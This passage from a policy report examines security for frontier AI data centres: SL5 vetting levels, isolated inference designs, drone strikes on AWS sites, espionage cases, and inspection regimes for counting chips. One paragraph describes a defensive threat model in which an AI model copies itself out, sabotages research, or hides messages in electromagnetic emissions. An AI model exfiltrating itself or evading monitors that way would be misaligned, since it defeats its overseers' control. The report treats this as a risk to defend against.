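Anything too large for the connection has to leave on encrypted physical media. Moving a model between sites would then require a courier, and the paper acknowledges that training one model across several sites might become infeasible.

### Who would need vetting

Every position in the company would get one of five "sensitivity levels", SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access it gives to protected models and critical systems.

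| Level | Obligations | Vetting | Entry to a Red Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Standard non-disclosure agreement; consent to monitoring | Background disclosure form; at SenL-1, a new check every 18 months | With an escort |
| SenL-3 | Also reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | Disclosure form | With an escort |
| SenL-4 | Also notice of travel; acceptance of two-person approval rules | Form, plus interviews with the person and their references | With an escort |
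| SenL-5 | Also special rules for custodians of weights; restrictions after leaving the job | As for SenL-4, with a new check every 13 months | Without an escort, but with two authorised people always present |

The requirement in the last column could cause trouble in offices as well as the server hall. Anywhere people can use the SL5 network has to be inside a Red Zone, including a company's offices in San Francisco. If the draft is read literally, a researcher at SenL-4 would need a SenL-5 escort just to sit at a terminal. The company would have to clear many more people to the top level or assign a lot of staff to escort duty, and the draft doesn't estimate how many.

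The disclosure form used in private vetting imitates the one the US government uses for security clearances, but a company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully consult. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such vetting may not be enough against a determined state, and that laboratories may need the government's help.

In her 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that the US government clearance process is too slow for the industry, and that many of the industry's technical staff aren't US citizens and would be impossible to replace. She also thought engineers would not agree to move to the desert to work beside the machines. She based her account of the workforce on informal contact with the companies. The SL5 draft doesn't settle how to screen non-citizens to an equivalent standard, or whether privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois would permit the monitoring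 it proposes.

### How the demands change with the threat

A site wouldn't have to follow every SCIF rule. Which ones apply depends on whether the company wants to prevent only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage, the theft of research ideas and dangerous behaviour by the AI models.

Thiergart and colleagues don't yet match particular rules to particular threats, but some matches are easy to guess. Soundproof walls help protect research ideas but do little for model weights, which contain billions of numbers, too many to pass on in conversation. A company worried about sabotage also has to consider power, cooling and fire suppression. The draft leaves open how to isolate these systems when several Red Zones share them.

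The draft treats a model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research as a kind of insider. Version 0.1 contains no measures designed only for that threat, but it says that many of the defences against foreign states would also help. For example, it suggests that an advanced model might send a hidden message by altering a machine's electromagnetic emissions, and that a shielded rack would block the message.

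The company also chooses the capability level at which a model comes under these rules. A developer that set the threshold high could keep most of its models outside the enclave and still follow the draft.

### RAND's design for running finished models

Much of the SL5 draft's complexity comes from researchers' constant need to run new code. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) also aims for SL5, but its "secure inference data centre" would only run models that have finished training.

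The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, so that breaking into one doesn't give an attacker the rest. Some of the traffic between them goes through data diodes, devices that physically let data travel in only one direction. An attacker might change a firewall's settings to let traffic flow both ways, but a diode has no return path to open. Since a user has to send a question and receive an answer, the design presumably needs separate inbound and outbound paths.

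RAND wants formally verified protocols wherever information does cross between parts. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design obeys its specification in every case the specification covers, whereas ordinary testing checks only the cases someone thought to try. A proof can't show that the specification included every danger, or that a factory built the chip as designed. The components would have as few features as possible, because each extra feature has to be verified and could be attacked.

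RAND says companies could build such a centre today with proven technologies, but acknowledges that the limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would make it unsuitable for general use. It would not suit a public chatbot with millions of users and frequent updates, for example. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and calls for detailed design and prototyping to begin.

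### Replacing a failed server

A routine repair, such as fixing one failed server in a large hall, shows most clearly how commercial practice differs from the SL5 draft. No operator has published a procedure for this repair, so the order of events here is a reconstruction from separate rules.

At a Microsoft site, server repairs go to a repair team, and a technician who works in the hall every day probably already has approved access to it. A contractor needs a new request with a business reason and a time limit, and must stay with an escort if management approves only an escorted visit.

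The replacement normally arrives as a scheduled delivery. Staff compare it with the ticket, tag it and scan it into the inventory. As an added precaution, Google keeps its loading dock separate from the rest of the data centre and requires a guard to be present for every delivery.

The technician then passes through the gate, the biometric check and the metal detector. Any maintenance equipment they carry needs its own approval. Cameras record the work at the rack, but Microsoft's published rules don't require a second person to be present. Before servicing a server in a Google rack with the automatic defences, staff would presumably move its work to another machine, since opening the door and case could otherwise trigger a wipe.

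Taking the old machine out requires more supervision. The system's owner authorises the removal, and a ticket records it. Two members of the operations team must supervise any storage device that leaves the secure area, and authorised staff stay with it until it is destroyed. The technician goes through the metal detector again and passes a final checkpoint. Afterwards, the company has the tickets, approvals, entry and exit logs, inventory scans and at least 90 days of video, unless local law sets a different period.

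Under the SL5 draft, preparation for repairs starts long before any equipment fails. The company gives the technician's job a sensitivity level, and the technician fills in the disclosure form and signs an access agreement. The company also keeps an inventory of its suppliers and inspects critical parts before first use, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. It tests a sample of its AI chips to confirm that they reject unsigned software and that the host computer can't read their protected memory.

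On the day of the repair, the technician leaves their phone outside and enters through the interlocking doors. If they don't hold SenL-5, someone who does must escort them continuously, and the company logs everything they do. Two authorised people must be present at all times. An escorted technician probably doesn't count as one of them, so a single repair could require three people.

A server in a Weight Enclave sits inside a shielded rack. Each company decides which actions need approval from two people, and opening that rack could be one of them. Tampering with a chip may make it erase its secrets. Once the new server is in place, its AI chips must authenticate themselves to the other chips before exchanging any data. They can also prove that they are running authorised firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. From then on, they run only code that has passed testing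 and carries a valid digital signature.

The SL5 draft has no specific rules for disposing of old servers. It expects companies to follow most of the controls in existing high-security government standards, and a later version will set out how these fit together. Commercial operators' published rules are currently more specific about old disks, although the draft is much stricter about personnel and replacement parts.

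### How many sites comply, and what it would cost

There is no known public count of AI data centres that meet SL5 or anything like it, partly because the industry has no finished standard to count against. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used security standards with the needs of sites that train frontier models. It found that most of the controls still apply, but that the standards were not designed for AI training. Operators therefore treat their sites as ordinary data centres or improvise their own rules, without a consistent way to prove that those rules work. The report also found that, outside classified settings, the standards rarely require enough protection against stray electronic signals.

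*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that the AI data centres now under construction are not on track to resist advanced state attackers. It assesses the industry as a whole and doesn't identify which sites fall short.

A US government standard is at an early stage. In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a first draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), and took comments until 25 September. The draft covers the computing systems and leaves the perimeter, buildings and staff to a related project, so it doesn't yet include rules on who may enter.

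Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft, but the draft says that the people named in it don't necessarily endorse everything it contains. No laboratory is known to have committed to the standard. If one announced that it had reached SL5, outsiders would have no evidence beyond the company's own statement.

The draft also does not estimate what compliance would cost. Epoch AI's cost model attributes roughly $12 billion per gigawatt to land, buildings and utilities, so a ten per cent increase in those costs would add about $1.2 billion to a one-gigawatt site, though the true increase could be much smaller or larger. Lost working time could matter as much as construction. Thiergart argued in her talk that the strict separation of information typical of secret government programmes would reduce laboratories' productivity by a prohibitive amount. She suggested that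 governments could offer cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach SL4 or SL5.

The delay in reaching SL5 depends on how early a company starts preparing. Chip makers need years to design the security features the draft requires, and must settle them before they finalise a chip. The task force behind the draft wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Only a company that had already ordered suitable chips and built suitable halls could do this.

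## The case for closing frontier sites to outsiders

Supporters of closed sites base their case on what an attacker would gain by getting in. They argue that only people needed for the work there should enter a frontier AI data centre, and that guards, vetting and criminal law should enforce this as strictly as at a secret military base.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of the case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to become decisive for military power and thought the leading laboratories treated security as an afterthought. He wanted data centres to be cut off from outside networks and to have physical security matching that of the best-protected military bases. The SL5 draft from Thiergart and colleagues would turn similar demands into building rules.

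The US government adopted part of this position in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It directed defence and intelligence officials to help companies stop foreign rivals from stealing advanced models, and to help secure the data centres that run them, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* explains that the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies. Agencies would share threat intelligence, strengthen physical security and help to vet staff, which Thiergart and colleagues doubt companies can do well enough alone. Companies can decline, so the memorandum doesn't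 close any site.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A rival who steals a frontier model's weights avoids the cost of training it.
2. Nobody can quickly replace a badly damaged frontier site.
3. As models become more capable, stealing one or stopping a rival's work becomes more valuable, so attackers will try harder.
4. Keeping outsiders away makes theft and sabotage much more difficult, at a cost worth paying.
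5. Operators and governments should therefore close frontier sites to everyone who isn't needed to run them.

The claim about theft needs some qualification. A thief needs a lot of chips to run a stolen model for many users, and would have to steal again to keep up when the developer releases a successor. Closing a site also doesn't stop rivals from learning from a model without its weights. In distillation, a rival puts large numbers of questions to a model and trains its own system on the answers. In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation attacks on American models, according to Government Executive.

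The claim that attackers will try harder is a forecast, though American officials already talk as if it were true. FBI Director Kash Patel has called protecting this technology one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Counterintelligence officials have their own reasons to stress the threat, but they also see evidence that the public doesn't.

Critics mostly attack the fourth step. Someone could accept that spies want the weights and hostile states want to destroy the machines, but still doubt that turning visitors away would stop either.

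### The March 2026 drone strikes

The clearest evidence that data centres have become military targets comes from the Gulf. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, Iranian drones hit sites belonging to Amazon's cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

AWS at first reported only that "objects" had struck a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The fire department cut the power, and about 60 AWS services in the region went down. Late the next day the company acknowledged that drones had "directly struck" two of its Emirati data centres. Another drone had landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) describes structural damage, disrupted power and further damage from the water used to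 fight the fires.

AWS designs its network to survive the loss of a building. It divides each region into at least three "availability zones", separate groups of data centres within 100 kilometres of each other. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that losing one data centre would normally matter little, because others in the same zone take over its work. Losing several could leave too little capacity. In the UAE the strikes badly impaired two of the three zones, according to W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. The third kept running, though some of its services suffered because they depended on the other two.

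In April, a second zone in Bahrain failed and took the whole region offline. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Altawell (2026), in *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, reports that nobody could independently verify the claim. In an undated statement, Amazon attributed the disruption in Bahrain to "the ongoing conflict" and asked customers to keep moving their work elsewhere.

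More than six months after the first strikes, the damaged sites were still mostly offline. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, reported more than 130 disrupted services in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, with only five restored in each place. Banking apps and company systems had gone down across the region. The UAE, which normally has strict rules about keeping domestic companies' data in the country, let some organisations move theirs abroad.

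On 15 September AWS conceded that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Work continued on the other two Emirati zones, including the one that had kept running in March. AWS said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its backup arrangements could withstand. Most customers had already moved by then, using backups or copying data they could still reach, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*.

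This is good evidence that a damaged data centre can stay out of action for a long time. It is weaker evidence about frontier AI, since the damaged sites were general cloud sites and nobody has reported that they trained frontier models. The continuing war must have slowed repairs, so a site in Ohio might recover faster. But a bank with backups can move to servers in another country, whereas a company training a frontier model would need to find another cluster with tens of thousands of available, closely connected chips.

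Stricter entry rules would not have protected against the strikes. AWS has guards, fences, cameras and alarms, but Chan notes that these exist to keep out intruders, not missiles. A no-drone zone does not stop a state at war either. The strikes are at most an argument for restricting where companies build data centres.

Iran's reasons for choosing these buildings are less certain. Its state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). That spring the Guards also threatened Microsoft, Oracle, Alphabet and Nvidia, which they accused of contributing to the attacks on Iran. A wartime government has an obvious motive to describe a commercial target as a military one, but if the claim is sincere,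 a company that takes on military work may make its buildings more likely targets.

### Spies and saboteurs in the United States

Outside the Gulf, the known cases are smaller, and some are still only allegations.

Prosecutors allege that in June 2026 a 23-year-old man broke into an electricity substation serving data centres in Mesa, Arizona, and tried to install an explosive device. He was burned in the attempt and called 911, according to KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026). The explosion and fire caused $150,000 of damage. A grand jury has indicted him on charges including arson and burglary, and his trial is due to begin on 10 March. KJZZ does not report a motive or any effect on the data centres.

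The substation belonged to the local power utility, so the data centres' own guards would not have been responsible for it. Barnett and Wilson, who direct security work at the British consultancy Toro Solutions, warn that a well-guarded data centre may depend on a far less protected substation or fibre route miles away. They sell advice on such problems, but the Arizona case fits their warning. If the argument for closure is sound, it must also apply to equipment that the site's operator doesn't own.

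The most prominent recent spying allegation concerns an OpenAI office in San Francisco. On 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Federal prosecutors charged one of the company's engineers with planting it, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). They say that executives often discussed unpublished research and dealings with government in the room. They also say that cameras recorded the engineer near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to join those meetings.

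A former OpenAI engineer is accused of planting a bug in an OpenAI office. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that his lawyer denies any foreign involvement and that OpenAI has no indication that he improperly accessed model weights. Prosecutors have since alleged that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for the engineer's wife and son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). No court has ruled on any of this. If the central allegation is true, it strengthens the case for vetting staff and limiting which rooms they can enter. It has little bearing on whether to restrict visitors to data centres, because the accused man already worked for the company.

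In another case, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account while secretly working with companies in China. Prosecutors also said that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as though he was at work when he was in China, which a system that records only badge scans would not detect.

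No one is known to have stolen AI chips from a frontier data centre, although Brookings notes that some of Nvidia's are small enough to smuggle.

None of these cases involves an outsider entering a frontier server hall. Supporters of closure can reply that good security would produce the same record, and that companies and intelligence agencies don't publish every attempt. Both points are reasonable, but they also make the danger hard to measure. So far, the public record supports vetting insiders and protecting power supplies more than it supports keeping out visitors.

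### Why some want frontier training kept at home

An American company can run a strict invitation-only site in the Gulf, but the host government can still search the building, demand data under its own laws or, in a serious dispute, seize the site. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted the most important clusters in the United States or close democratic allies. He feared that a Gulf state might take the model weights or the data centre itself at a critical moment, or threaten to do so for leverage.

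Brookings is more cautious. It agrees that host governments may have legal powers to compel companies to disclose data or change how a site operates, and that even close allies' laws don't always match American interests. It also worries that a country hosting a large share of American AI capacity would gain influence over Washington, because moving the machines would be slow and expensive, and it offers the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips as an imperfect comparison. Yet it finds that none of these risks necessarily makes foreign sites unacceptable. Over the coming months, it plans to develop a method for deciding which kinds of work can go to which countries. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supports the project.

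A site's distance from enemies matters too. The UAE faced more than 2,800 Iranian drones and missiles during the war, and its planned data centre campus would draw 5 gigawatts, far more than any site running today. OpenAI agreed to be the first tenant there but had not signed a lease by September, Hindustan Times reports, citing people familiar with the matter. Emirati officials have suggested building underground and placing drone defences nearby. Brookings doubts that such measures would reliably stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones or protect the site's power supply.

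The case for building abroad is largely about speed and money. American projects can wait years for a grid connection, and some states are considering a halt to new data centres, while Gulf governments offer cheap energy, quick permits and investment. The war has not deterred every company. Amazon and Microsoft said in August that they would still open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year, and Microsoft is building a 200-megawatt site in Abu Dhabi.

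One compromise would be to train models at home and run them abroad. This is practical because users notice delays when a model answers from far away, whereas training can happen almost anywhere. Training at home would also keep the machines that are hardest to replace away from hostile neighbours. But this arrangement does much less to prevent theft, because any site that runs a model needs a copy of its weights. A developer that wanted both kinds of protection would have to keep its best models at home or build something like RAND's highly secure inference centre overseas.

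Governments can also use control over chip exports to restrict who enters data centres abroad. The United States requires export licences to send advanced chips to many countries. In December 2024, Axios reported that the licence for a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE required the company to keep out people from countries under US arms embargoes and people on a US trade blacklist. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved chip exports to the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". No detailed public version of those requirements is known, so outsiders can't tell whether they resemble the Microsoft terms or how well anyone checks them.

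Such conditions give the exporting country the most leverage before delivery. Afterwards, it can refuse to send more chips or to support those already installed, but it can't easily take them back. Export conditions also bind only the company, so they don't constrain the host state's police or a neighbour's air force.

### Might closed sites invite attack?

The main strategic objection to fortified, secret sites is that rivals may fear what is happening inside them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describes how that fear could lead to sabotage. If one country seems close to AI powerful enough to give it lasting dominance, its rivals can't safely wait to find out whether it succeeds or loses control of the system and endangers everyone.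 They would rather disable the project first, by hacking it or, as a last resort, bombing the data centres.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Neither side tries to gain dominance because each expects the other to wreck the attempt. The standoff depends on large AI projects being visible and vulnerable. Hendrycks and his colleagues therefore argue against a secret, Manhattan Project-style race for superintelligence, which rivals would probably detect and treat as a threat.

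Closing a site could make things worse in two ways. If rivals can't tell whether a sealed building holds a weapons project or an ordinary commercial model, they may assume it's a weapons project. And if guards, vetting and isolated networks rule out quiet sabotage, a frightened rival may have no option left but a missile strike. It would also have a reason to strike before the fortifications were finished.

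Supporters of closure can fairly reply that most of the measures they want protect against theft and infiltration and would do little against a bomb. A sealed server hall is still visible to satellites and depends on outdoor equipment, so a rival that relied on being able to destroy it could still do so. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself recommends strong protection for model weights, mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors, whom the threat of retaliation may not deter. The reply is much weaker for underground sites, or for projects whose existence a government tries to hide.

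Leaving sites open to attack is also dangerous. If sabotage is cheap and easy to deny, a rival may try it over a much smaller grievance than a bid for world dominance. It may also misjudge how far along a project is. Deterrence of this kind requires each side to recognise when the other has gone too far, and AI progress has no obvious equivalent of a missile launch. Iran's March strikes don't settle the matter either way. They hit commercial sites that were neither secret nor fortified, but the war had already begun, and there is no sign that fear of a frontier model motivated the strikes.

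Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest building large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also suggest being more open about what the sites do. Remote sites suit supporters of closure because such sites are easier to guard. Openness is harder to reconcile with closure, because a rival would have little reason to trust a government's own description of a building that no outsider could enter.

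## The case for guaranteed entry by inspectors

Supporters of guaranteed entry argue that a government's rivals can't rely on its assurance that nothing dangerous is happening inside an AI data centre unless they can check it. These supporters accept fences, staff vetting and limits on visitors, but only if named outsiders have a right to physically enter the building. By contrast, audit laws, EU powers over AI companies and evaluators embedded in a laboratory deal mainly with models and records.

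Most of the promises that need checking are about chips. A country might agree, for example, not to move its AI chips in secret or not to train a model above a certain size. Satellites are little help in verifying either promise. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and no image shows whether the chips inside are training a new model or running a finished one.

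The case for guaranteed entry assumes that countries have made a commitment for inspectors to check. No treaty limits AI training or the number of AI chips a country may own. The nearest equivalent today is an American export licence, which can require a foreign buyer to keep the chips at a declared location.

### From a declaration to a guarded gate

Scher and Thiergart imagine the United States and China checking on each other, when each is willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. Their simplest way to check needs no new technology.

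Each country declares every data centre that holds AI chips, and a central register records each chip's owner and location. Inspectors then visit the sites, pick chips at random and compare their unique identifiers with the register.

Once inspectors have counted the chips, the chips have to stay where they are. Scher and Thiergart propose perimeter and portal monitoring, in which both sides continuously watch a site's boundary and gates and check what goes in and out. They think ordinary fences and cameras would probably be good enough if both sides could monitor them. Inspectors would also watch the racks through cameras, which they would probably install themselves. They could also compare the site's power use with what the declared chips should draw, although this is difficult if old and new chips share a building.

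New chips are easier to follow because fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced ones. Monitors could track each chip from the factory to its data centre. Companies could also move their chips into a few large data centres, while still owning them, so that there are fewer places to watch.

| Measure | Technical feasibility | Time to design and introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
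| Counting chips and checking their identifiers | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of perimeter and gates | High | Under 2 years |
| Locating chips by how fast they answer a signal | High | 2–4 years |
| Secure processor beside each chip to enforce agreed rules | Medium | 2–5 years |

A "high" rating means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle. The estimated times assume worldwide political will like America's after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their estimates quick and preliminary, and have low confidence in most of them. Two years later, no government is known to have started on the register, which they thought would take less than a year.

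Chips that report their own location could one day replace some visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes software Nvidia is developing that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it answers a trusted server. But a state that possesses the chip has plenty of time to attack it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) argues that such an attack would usually leave physical damage, which a later inspection could find. On that view, inspectors would still need a right of entry, even if they used it less often.

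### How many chips to check

Avellar and Grunewald describe how an inspection would work under American export controls. The inspectors would come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, or from private auditors accredited by BIS, though no such accreditation system exists yet. Before the visit, the company would send its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff accompanying the inspectors. The inspectors would then check a random sample of chips, photograph them and file a report.

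A company might try to deceive inspectors with fake equipment. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used dummy servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test whether the equipment works and to check the labels for signs of tampering. A stronger but slower check would be to switch on a chip and verify its identity with a cryptographic key.

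Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. Suppose a fraction *f* of the declared chips is missing. A chip picked at random is present with probability 1 − *f*, so *n* independent checks will all miss the gap with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To have a probability *c* of finding at least one missing chip, the inspectors need:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *f*)

If 1% of the chips are missing, inspectors need 299 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. If 0.1% are missing, they need 2,995.

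The formula doesn't include the total number of chips, so a site with a million chips needs about the same sample as one with 50,000. But 1% of a million is 10,000 chips, enough for a sizeable data centre. Inspectors looking for a fixed number of missing chips therefore need a bigger sample as the total grows. The world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, by one 2026 count. If they were all on a register, finding a gap of 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 6,050 checks, and a gap of 1,000 about 60,500.

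These figures assume that inspectors choose at random from the whole register, and that the host can't predict their choice or fill a gap before they arrive. The formula also treats each draw as independent. In practice inspectors wouldn't check the same chip twice, so they would need fewer checks. If ten chips were missing from a site of 10,000, about 2,590 checks would be enough instead of 2,995.

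Each check must also be accurate. Inspectors would need 598 checks to find a 1% gap if dummy servers fooled them half the time, and no sample would be large enough if the dummies always fooled them.

Even an honest site will have some mismatches. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, if a register were a year out of date, 299 checks would have about a 74% chance of finding at least one innocent mismatch. A missing chip is therefore a reason to ask questions, and the register has to be updated as chips are replaced.

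*SciCheck* (2026) tested the same arithmetic on records of AI training instead of chips. With a tenth of a training run faked and ten random checks, the formula predicted that at most 35% of the faked records would pass, but between 31% and 49% did, depending on the type of model. In the worst group, 22 of 45 fakes passed, and in 21 of those all ten checks had landed on genuine segments. The formula gives the odds over many inspections, so an inspectorate that visited only a few sites could miss a larger share of fakes than it predicts.

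### Checking what the chips are doing

Even when every chip is accounted for, the chips could be training a forbidden model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that each chip should occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, at moments its owner can't predict. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check whether the fingerprints matched them. Inspectors would need to find only one incriminating chip from each large run.

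The paper estimates how many inspectors this would take. It assumes a world with 10 million chips, each three times as powerful as Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023. Inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a training run of 10²⁵ operations, roughly half the computing used to train GPT-4, within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 people, compared with the 280 inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. Doubling the number of chips would roughly double the work.

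No AI chip on sale is known to keep such a record. The proposal also exempts some chips, because nobody can reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder method that could work with existing chips. Operators would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128 and limit the data that can pass between groups. The connections could be fast enough for a finished model to answer questions in text, but too slow for thousands of chips to train a new model together efficiently. Inspectors could confirm the limits by looking at the network equipment and watching it on camera, without seeing any code. But the limits might prevent permitted work with images or video, and they could fail to stop a new training method that needed less communication between chips.

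### Counting missiles at Votkinsk

Perimeter and portal monitoring comes from nuclear arms control. It began under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's fact sheet *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*. Each country could station up to 30 inspectors around the clock at a former missile plant in the other. The Americans went to Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets to Magna, Utah.

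The 1991 START treaty, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, continued the practice. American monitors at Votkinsk could look at and measure every vehicle leaving the plant, and search any large enough to hold a missile covered by the treaty. They also recorded a unique identifier on each new missile. Arms Control Wonk's *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* (2009) explains that missiles were counted at the gate because mobile missiles are very hard to find once they have left.

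The State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* gave inspectors the right to install their own equipment and store spare parts at the site, so they did not have to rely on their hosts' cameras.

For nearly 15 years under START, monitoring at Russia's Votkinsk missile plant gave the United States a running count of the missiles leaving the plant, without access to the production line. The count couldn't prove that Russia wasn't building missiles elsewhere, so the United States still needed satellites and other intelligence.

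Chips would be harder to monitor at a gate than missiles. A guard can let through a car too small to hold a missile, but an AI chip fits in a rucksack, so monitors would have to search people and bags as well as lorries. Some commercial sites already do part of this with metal detectors. Model weights can also leave through a cable, which monitors at the gate would not detect. Scher and Thiergart suggest that both sides might monitor network traffic too, but they don't work out how.

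The arrangement at Votkinsk also lasted only as long as Russia agreed to it. By mid-2001 Russia no longer had monitoring rights at either American plant, partly because the United States had stopped making the missile concerned, but American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk. When START expired in December 2009, Washington wanted to extend the monitoring, but Moscow refused and the last 20 inspectors left, according to AFP's *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact* (2009). The imbalance in monitoring rights may help to explain Moscow's refusal.

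The next treaty, New START, replaced the permanent monitors with a duty to give notice within 48 hours of a missile leaving a factory. It kept inspections at military bases, but in January 2023 the United States accused Russia of refusing them, and Russia suspended its participation the following month, as NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* records. A state could refuse inspectors in the same way under an AI treaty that guaranteed them entry.

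### Supercomputers sold with conditions

Governments have also used inspections to control computers. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their technology exports through a committee called CoCom. A declassified Intelligence Community Staff file, *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976), includes a presidential directive that set American terms for selling computers to Communist countries.

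CoCom would automatically approve the sale of a computer below a certain speed limit after 28 days if the sale met the conditions. The buyer had to promise peaceful use and give the seller's representatives free access to the computer. The representatives visited every month, or every quarter for weaker machines, to check that the computer hadn't moved and was still doing the approved work, and then reported to the licensing authorities. Computers above that speed limit needed individual approval.

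Governments also restricted who could use supercomputers. The State Department's *Domestic Safeguards for Supercomputers* (1985) refers to an international regime that barred nationals of the countries under CoCom controls from using them. According to an opinion article republished by the technology news site OODA Loop, Soviet buyers had to accept permanent foreign monitors and hand over data from the machines for American intelligence to analyse. The directive required only periodic visits, so any permanent monitors must have been a condition of particular sales.

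These safeguards let governments approve some sales they might otherwise have blocked. In August 1990, Control Data obtained a licence to ship six mainframes worth $32 million to the Soviet Union for safety studies of civilian reactors. The company called them the most powerful computers the West had ever sent there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets* (1990).

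It is harder to say how much cheating the visits prevented. The inspectors worked for the seller, which presumably wanted more orders. The White House could also override the rules. In 1976 it approved a Control Data sale to China on foreign policy grounds, even though the sale didn't meet the usual safeguards. China later resisted American visits to high-performance computers until a 1998 agreement allowed some, with substantial limits.

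Many illegal shipments were never inspected. According to draft findings in the Intelligence Community Staff's file, most diversions happened in Western Europe, after goods had left the United States under a valid licence. The Commerce Department's enforcement office had no systematic way to uncover deliberate diversion. In the 1975 financial year, three professional staff reviewed 2,324 intelligence reports, and the office arranged only 76 checks on goods after shipment. Monthly visits to a computer in Moscow could not reveal a second computer that a front company had bought in Vienna.

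Ordinary computers then became so powerful that controls on special ones mattered less. Soon after the Cold War, Goodman, Levin and colleagues observed in *High-Performance Computing*, a joint American and Russian study, that manufacturers were building supercomputers out of commercial processors so small that a suitcase could hold hundreds of them. AI chips are easier to control today because so few companies can make them. If older or cheaper chips become good enough to train dangerous models, inspectors could face the same problem.

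### An "IAEA for AI"

A permanent inspectorate would need an organisation to run it. The usual model is the IAEA, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would help member countries gain access to AI and its benefits, set safety requirements, and check that members followed them.

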